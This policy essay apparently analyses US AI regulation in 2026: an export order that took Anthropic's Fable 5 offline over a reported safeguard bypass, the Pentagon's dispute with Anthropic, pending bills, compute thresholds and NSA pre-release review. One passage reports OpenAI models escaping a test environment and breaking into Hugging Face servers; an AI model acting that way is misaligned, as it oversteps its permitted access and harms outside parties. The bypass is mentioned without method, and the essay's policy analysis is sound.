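Product regulators have dealt with deliberate attacks before. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Within six weeks the FDA had ordered manufacturers to use packaging that would reveal tampering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA required stronger cockpit doors and went on certifying aircraft, while Congress gave passenger screening to a new security agency. AI could have a similar division of labour, with one body testing models before release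 and another watching for people who attack their safeguards.

Ordinary product rules already deal with irreversible harm. The FDA checks drugs before sale because a death from a bad drug can't be undone. Some of the harm from AI models may be irreversible too, but a hosted model is much easier to recall than a drug. Anthropic had Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, while recalled pills can sit in bathroom cabinets for years. Published weights are more like a pathogen, since nobody can recall the copies. American laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, the FBI checks their staff, and health and agriculture officials inspect them. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for controlling models before anyone publishes their weights, but a weaker one for the June order, which concerned a hosted model.

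A regulator has good reason to keep a working bypass secret, since publishing it would teach people to use it, but the regulator can still explain its decision. The Commerce Department could have told the public which ability worried it and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, which is roughly what four members of Congress asked for.

Security agencies have a clear advantage when the worry is a foreign state. An aviation inspector has no way of knowing whether a distributor in a neutral country supplies Russian military intelligence. But product rules and security rules can apply to the same thing. A jet engine needs the FAA's approval and may also need an export licence. The laws on explosives and pathogens also restrict some foreigners, but the pathogen rules single out nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The group in the June order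 was far larger and included Canadians.

Each of these problems has come up before, but a frontier model is unusual in having all of them at once. The explosives rules rely on having few buyers, the medicine rules on a named use, and the pathogen rules on a list of germs. A model sold to everyone for every purpose fits none of these rules. That is a good reason for Congress to write a new law, but a much weaker reason to control the model by private letter.

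### The powers were at hand

Michael Froman, who heads the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a simpler explanation in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and he argues that without one the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls and supply-chain designations.

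The export letter was convenient because it needed no public notice, hearing or agreement from other departments, and it was hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, as the startup Legion LegalTech did, but not just that the decision was unreasonable. Companies have much better protection when the government wants to recall a product such as a pressure cooker.

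The Fable 5 case also supports Froman's explanation. Somebody reported a defect, the company withdrew and repaired the product, and it went back on sale. This closely resembled an ordinary recall, except that the government used export law to bring it about. If officials had been free to choose any remedy, they would hardly have chosen one that applied only to foreigners.

The administration was partly responsible for the lack of other tools. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that President Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 order in the first week of his second term. Under that order, the Commerce Department was to collect developers' safety test results for powerful dual-use models. Similar results might have helped officials judge Amazon's report, though they wouldn't have given anyone the power to withdraw a model.

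Congress hadn't filled the gap either. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, three months after the order, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor.

The government probably chose export law mainly because there was no general AI law. Its worry about foreign access may also have been sincere, especially after the dispute over the South Korean partner, and export law is the natural tool for that. Even if a general AI law passed, the government might keep using export letters, because they would still be quicker and harder to challenge than a decision under the new law.

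### Punishing a disfavoured company

Officials can also use fast, lightly reviewed powers to punish a company they dislike. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises this concern about both export controls and the review of models, because the June order came soon after a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details that contract dispute. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use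 the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Such designations exist to exclude suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before.

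Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its main argument was that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military was using it. The government later abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining justification was that officials no longer trusted the company, partly because of what it had told the press.

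The Pentagon's behaviour also counted against it. While the two restrictions were in place, it had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million. It kept negotiating with the company after the designation. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was also hard to explain, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

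Four weeks later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

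Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, also worried that heavily restricted models might shut down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's account makes this seem less likely. She found that Anthropic could enforce its rules on military use only through the contract, and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model. The one incident the government kept raising in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

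The appeals court had shown in April that it was willing to defer to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions.

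Both courts accept that the Pentagon can buy its AI from someone else. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a firm that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in May, telling the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy the model, according to *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Lin has the better argument about the wider ban, which she blocked, but the appeals court's position is easier to defend for the Pentagon's own systems.

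On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

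None of this proves that the Commerce Department was retaliating in June, since its order came from a different department than the designation and concerned a different problem. But the designation shows that the concern about punishment is realistic, and an export order would be harder to expose. Lin could read the memo behind the Pentagon's decision and ask whether the decision was arbitrary, while a judge reviewing an export letter would have much less room to do so.

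Public standards would make favouritism harder to hide. If two pressure cookers have the same faulty lid and the government recalls only one, the other maker's customers can notice and ask why. In June, officials said rival models fell below the bar Mythos had set, but nobody outside the government could check because officials hadn't published it. A product regulator can still favour one firm, for instance by inspecting its rivals more strictly.

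### Which other rules would have reached Fable 5?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch and two days before the order. He calls for outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

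*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as FDA-style testing. But Amodei's essay uses the FAA as its model and mentions drugs only as an analogy, along with cars and aeroplanes. The difference matters because, by Amodei's figure, the regulatory process for a drug takes seven or eight years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with two newer versions in five months. The FAA can also act quickly after approval. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

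Amodei's rules would have covered Fable 5 if the threshold were low enough, but they might well have allowed its release. The testers would probably have seen much the same evidence as the outside experts who found no universal jailbreak before the launch. The government could then have reversed the release over Amazon's report only by finding the risk unacceptable, and the report is poor evidence that it was.

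The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, already in force, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

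Amazon's bypass probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident under these state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while a federal draft called the Great American AI Act does not. The federal draft might therefore have required Anthropic to report the bypass.

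The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August, seven weeks after the June order, and can now require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Member states must also extend ordinary product law to software by 9 December 2026, under a directive that treats AI systems as products and makes their developers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Liability law would not have helped with Amazon's bypass, because nobody had a loss to sue over.

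China requires a security assessment and a filing with its internet regulator before a company offers a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, and argue that review before release is therefore compatible with a fast-moving industry. They are right about the speed, but the system looks less effective as protection against cyber attacks, since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working browser exploits, while these rules were in force. The reviews also focus heavily on political content, which has little to do with exploits.

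*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would go further than the state laws. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule | Status in June 2026 | What it would have required for Fable 5 | Could it have taken Fable 5 offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
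| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plan, incident reports | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Much the same, with audits in Illinois | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, enforcement from August | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports | In the EU only, from August |
| China's filing system | In force | Nothing, as Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China | No |
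| Amodei's proposal | Published on 10 June | Outside tests before release | Yes, for an unacceptable risk |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not yet introduced | Independent verification | Yes, if dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Not yet introduced | Government approval before release | Yes, if dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet drafted | Tests by government staff inside the company | Yes, including by emergency order |

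The MONITOR Act would have changed the timing most. Anthropic would have needed approval before 9 June, so the argument about safeguards would have happened before anyone depended on the model. But approval wouldn't have revealed a bypass that Amazon found only after the launch. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act fit that kind of problem most closely, and they would have applied to both Americans and foreigners.

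The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That seems to cover a model that breaks into a company's systems by mistake. But if a criminal tells the model to break in, the break-in is intended, so the victim might still recover nothing from the developer.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, but the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress had passed it on the day Fable 5 launched, most of its rules would have begun in December 2027. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks models can finish would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Hashim and colleagues are right to call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

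The July version of the FRONTIER Act provided for public reports on each new model, licensed private verifiers and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, pointed out that it would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. The December version leaves stronger state laws alone but still contains no binding federal safety standards. A government using it to block a model would therefore have to explain what "dangerous" meant without a standard to refer to, which would leave some of June's problem unsolved.

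Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Amazon's report would have fallen far short of that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems correct, given how easily the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5. Having an independent judge decide is a reasonable response to the events of June, but if the judge has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent, the decision may come too late to prevent it.

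As of early December, none of the three federal bills had become law.

### Where should the line be?

Any of these laws has to define which models it covers, and the simplest measure is the computing power used in training. Biden's 2023 order set its line at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts with a standard approximation:

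C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer who stopped at 16 trillion would stay under the American threshold with practically the same model.

The line also goes out of date. Suppose developers get three times as much from the same computing power each year, as in the earlier example about followers catching up. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and would fall below even the EU's line soon after. Something like this has already happened with general ability. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less training compute.

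*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Ukraine's military already uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models as weapons, on cheap hardware. A large model for drug discovery could exceed a compute threshold without threatening anyone. The paper also argues that a threshold is easy to bargain away if nobody has defined the harm it is meant to prevent. The Commerce Department issued worldwide compute-based controls in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw them, mostly citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy.

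Their argument is persuasive for military targeting, which needs only a narrow skill. It is weaker for the abilities at issue in June, because larger models have tended to be better at working through large, unfamiliar codebases. Still, a compute threshold could not have settled the June dispute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they took the same computing power to train, and officials and Anthropic disagreed only about the safeguards.

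Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponisation by intent and effects, as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause harm or create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially help someone else do so. A model that can write exploits for unknown flaws would count regardless of what its developer intended. This definition is closer to what people fear, but it is very broad and, taken literally, might cover every frontier model on the market. Good translation software can give one side an advantage in a conflict, and any model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

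Testing what a model can do avoids some of these problems, but the result depends heavily on how the test is run. In the Lyptus Research tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could finish cyber tasks of about three hours, and a larger token budget raised that to more than ten. If a law applied to models that could finish tasks longer than eight hours, this model would be exempt when tested on the smaller budget and covered when tested on the larger one. The law would also have to specify whether testers leave the safeguards on. Fable 5 might have passed as fairly harmless with its safeguards on, but would have scored like Mythos 5 without them.

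Proposed laws have mostly left such details for later. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules gave much more detail on how they would override state laws than on thresholds or methods of measurement.

Actual harm is the surest evidence that a model is dangerous, but it is also the last evidence to appear. A law that applies only after deaths or losses will rarely restrict a harmless model, but it would not have applied to Fable 5 in June.

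Regulators would probably do best to use compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide what happens next, as Amodei proposes. Compute is easy to check, and using it spares small developers the cost of testing. A regulator could still require tests of a smaller model that performed suspiciously well. Regulators can use incidents to check whether the tests measure the right things.

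That leaves the disagreement from June about whether to compare a model with a fixed level of danger or with what attackers can already get. If the fixed level were set at Mythos 5's ability, more models would need control as the industry caught up, eventually including open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be withdrawn afterward. If models were instead compared with existing tools, Mythos 5 would stop needing control once an open-weight model matched it, although an attacker could do as much damage with it as before. A law could use the fixed level to decide which models to test and secure before release, and the comparison to decide whether taking a model offline would still achieve anything.

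## How does the US review models before release?

The US government asks AI companies to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before any other outsiders get them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes this voluntary and gives no agency the power to block a release. But officials have already delayed one major release by asking, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The detailed rules are secret, so most of what the public knows comes from the order, a lawsuit and unnamed sources.

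### What the executive order sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models". It leaves the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, to decide, using classified tests, how advanced a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count.

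Whether the order covers a model depends only on its cyber ability. A model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Neither would a model that did Stripe's migration in an hour, unless it was also good at attacking software. The order doesn't mention training compute, which Biden's 2023 order used to determine which models it covered.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer gives officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen their own systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

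The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how much longer the public might wait. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, gave the government 90 days.

Several agencies share the work:

| Body | Part in the order |
|---|---|
| NSA (Pentagon) | Sets the classified threshold and helps design the review |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws and helps design the review |
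| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Helps design the review and defends civilian government systems |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on the threshold, the review and the clearinghouse |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (Commerce) | Advises on the review |

According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had already been voluntarily giving models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, since 2024. The order moved the main decision from a civilian body to an intelligence agency. The institute warned that any such choke point would eventually be used as a political tool, however good the intentions behind it.

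The order also states that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created one anyway without a law to base it on, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. That is probably right about a general permit system. But the clause limits only that section of the order, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

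### The clearinghouse

The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and get the most urgent patches out first. Without it, three companies' agents might scan the same open-source library and find the same flaw. The volunteer maintainer would then get three long reports about one bug, while a worse flaw in another library went unaddressed.

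The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for the clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as a Treasury operation that was already running by then and whose participants included open-source developers.

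By September, the system looked more modest than the one officials had announced. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described it as relying on VINCE, an existing platform for reporting flaws. Commentators doubted that CERT/CC, which runs VINCE, could handle the number of reports AI produces, and that doubt seems reasonable given how many flaws the Glasswing partners alone had found. Commentators also worried that keeping records of so many unpatched flaws in one place would attract thieves.

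GOLD EAGLE also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share this kind of information. Congress has to keep renewing those protections, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The best-documented review took place before the government had finished writing the rules. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and the officials had asked for a limited preview first. It had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limit "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day.

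The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended. Officials didn't explain what they checked in that time or what would have made them refuse.

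OpenAI probably would not have staged the release without government pressure, given Altman's complaint, although Anthropic had staged its release of Mythos Preview in April. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. The government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, so nobody needed to threaten OpenAI openly.

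### The seven-page framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews. They met the deadline, but the White House wouldn't reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to get the text. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

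The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reply, which lists 30 records and releases none of them:

| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

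The 28 messages average one every three days, so officials were clearing partners regularly, although many of the messages may concern the same model.

The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework. The exemption it used applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or the government classified the document later. As of early November, there was no public ruling on the question, the framework remained unpublished, and the White House had announced no amendments to it.

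Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it focuses on the cybersecurity risks of top American models and exempts open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports the exemption. Both accounts date from early August, so the policy may have changed.

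There are decent reasons for the exemption for open-weight models. They have been several months behind, so the NSA would usually have already seen the same abilities in a hosted model. A voluntary American scheme can't cover Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, and a review that only American open-weight developers faced would help their Chinese competitors. But nobody can recall published weights, so the exemption removes the review where a mistake would be permanent. An American open-weight model as good at cyber attacks as Mythos 5 would apparently need no review, while a hosted model of the same ability would. Exempting models below the threshold would have made more sense than exempting all open-weight models.

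The Morning Dispatch names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details of the review framework. Semafor reported that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings (cited in Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

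The framework could also affect allied governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch. If the US insisted on reviewing later models first, the institute might have less time to find problems in them, or get no early access at all.

### Is it a licence in practice?

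Under a licensing system, a company applies for approval, waits for it and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. OpenAI showed its plans to the government, waited and launched widely after officials agreed. No law set a penalty for refusing, but the June export order showed what officials could do to a company that displeased them.

Critics from opposite political sides therefore use the same phrase. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Fortune (2026) reported. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to write the rules and courts to review the decisions.

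The description fits GPT-5.6 well. There is less evidence for later models, since the public doesn't know which of them the government reviewed or whether the companies waited for permission. No company is known to have launched a model after officials asked it to wait, so outsiders can't tell what the government would do. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria and some way to appeal, so in that respect the voluntary arrangement may leave a developer worse off.

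### What Axios reported about the NSA

VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, wrote on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". His article doesn't name its sources, the "several" models that the administration rejected or pulled back, or the legal power the administration used. Those models could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If any were never released because officials refused them, the review is much closer to compulsory than the executive order suggests.

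The article also describes private talks about encryption that began in the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

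*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA, the agency most closely involved, disputed accounts that it had asked companies to pause encryption research. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and not specifically to the NSA, so someone else in the government may have made it. So far, the reports of the pause come only from unnamed sources.

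On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House shared the statement, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised the companies' cooperation with the government.

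### Why this concern depends on computing power

The joint statement can be true even if the companies believe they could break some encryption with enough computing power. Encryption is secure when breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. One common method relies on multiplication, which is much easier to do than to reverse. Multiplying the prime numbers 61 and 53 gives 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. When the product has more than 600 digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in any useful time.

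If the best attack takes 2ᵇ steps and the attacker's machines can do r steps a second, the attack takes

t = 2ᵇ / r

seconds. A mathematical weakness reduces b. For an attacker with an imaginary set of machines that does a billion billion steps a second, the times would be:

| Steps needed | Time to break |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁰ | about a second |

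A discovery that cut the attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would reduce the work by a factor of about 270 million, but the attack would still take too long to threaten anyone. Another discovery of the same size would cut it to 2⁷² steps, which would take little more than an hour. The companies could therefore be right that today's weaknesses are harmless, and officials could also be right to worry about further discoveries.

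"Enough compute" could mean two things, and VandeHei's article doesn't make clear which the companies meant. It could mean enough to carry out a known attack, which only a few states and companies could afford, and they would have to pay again for each key they broke. Or it could mean enough to run thousands of AI agents until they discovered a better attack. The result might fit in a short paper, and anyone who stole or rediscovered it could use it cheaply. The emphasis on progress in mathematics suggests the second meaning.

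Encryption suits such a search because software can check the answer almost instantly. An agent that proposes two primes can check them by multiplying. A company could set as many agents to work on a cipher as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. But more agents would improve the odds only if a shortcut exists, so the companies' belief that they could succeed is a forecast, even if they know their models better than anyone else.

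This makes encryption the clearest case of a danger that depends on computing power. The June dispute was about who could use a model and with what safeguards, but a company could run a code-breaking project inside its own data centre, with no customers, no jailbreak and no release of the model.

Pre-release review can easily miss that kind of project, because the executive order's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release. A pause would stop the company from using its chips for the work. But it would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to know what the agents were doing, and much ordinary mathematics research might look similar to such a project.

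The pause might not gain much time either. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third might too. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work, and *AI labs told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, Axios reports* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers. Replacing the weak encryption is a more lasting defence. On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant encryption immediately. The switch is urgent even if an attack is years away, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them when an attack becomes practical.

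### How much should be secret?

It is fairly easy to defend keeping the tests and the encryption findings secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state that knew them would learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. If details of how a cipher fails were published before people had replaced it, every rival would know where to attack. Even a warning without details reveals some information, which may be why the talks stayed private for months.

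The government also has a reasonable case for hiding the names of trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists. A public list would help anyone trying to steal a powerful model, because a small utility with early access could be easier to break into than the company that made the model.

These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. At least six companies were due to learn its contents, and an official called it unclassified. The government could black out any sensitive lines and still publish who decides, how long a review lasts and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The government says it can't release even part of the 60 pages, which is hard to believe when private companies have to follow the procedure.

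Publication would let companies check that they were being treated equally. A small developer may now find out what the government wants only when it has a model ready and customers waiting. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the Democrats might never learn of the decision and so be unable to challenge it.

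If the government published its tests, outsiders could also find mistakes in them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Morning Dispatch that the public can't judge the tests' quality or relevance. Protect Democracy's lawsuit offers a comparison with an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation the same day, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Other developers could use both reports to look for the same problem in their own systems, but they can't tell whether the government's review would catch it.

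The NSA is an awkward choice as sole judge because part of its job is breaking codes, so it could be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret. Its prompt warning about encryption is evidence that it did not do so in this case. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has both the skill and the staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis, which may well be true.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could check classified tests without publishing them. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes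 the NSA, and might hesitate to contradict it. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, would be simpler, would expose no test questions, and would at least let a rural hospital find out whether it qualifies.

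## Do limits on access contain the capability, and what do they cost?

Limits on access can keep most people from using a dangerous AI ability for some months, but they are unlikely to contain it for good. The value of the delay depends on how much defenders repair before attackers catch up, and in 2026 defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. The June order also did harm by taking tools away from defenders and giving other countries a reason to distrust American models.

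### The case for holding a model back

Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that controls a town's water pumps. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while the water company has to find the flaw, get a patch, test it and install it at every pumping station. If the company gets the model six months earlier, it may finish first. Delaying attackers' access helps even if they will eventually get the same ability.

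Limiting access works best with a hosted model, because its developer can choose the first users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Officials who are unsure whether a model is dangerous have a good reason to wait, because nobody can take back its weights once they are released, whereas delaying a harmless model by three months means losing only three months of its benefits.

Some people want to stop the most dangerous abilities from spreading at all. The policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes a plan to do this that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The plan's reasoning is that slowing the spread isn't enough, because some terrorists would use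 a model with these abilities if they could, and a single success might kill thousands or even millions of people.

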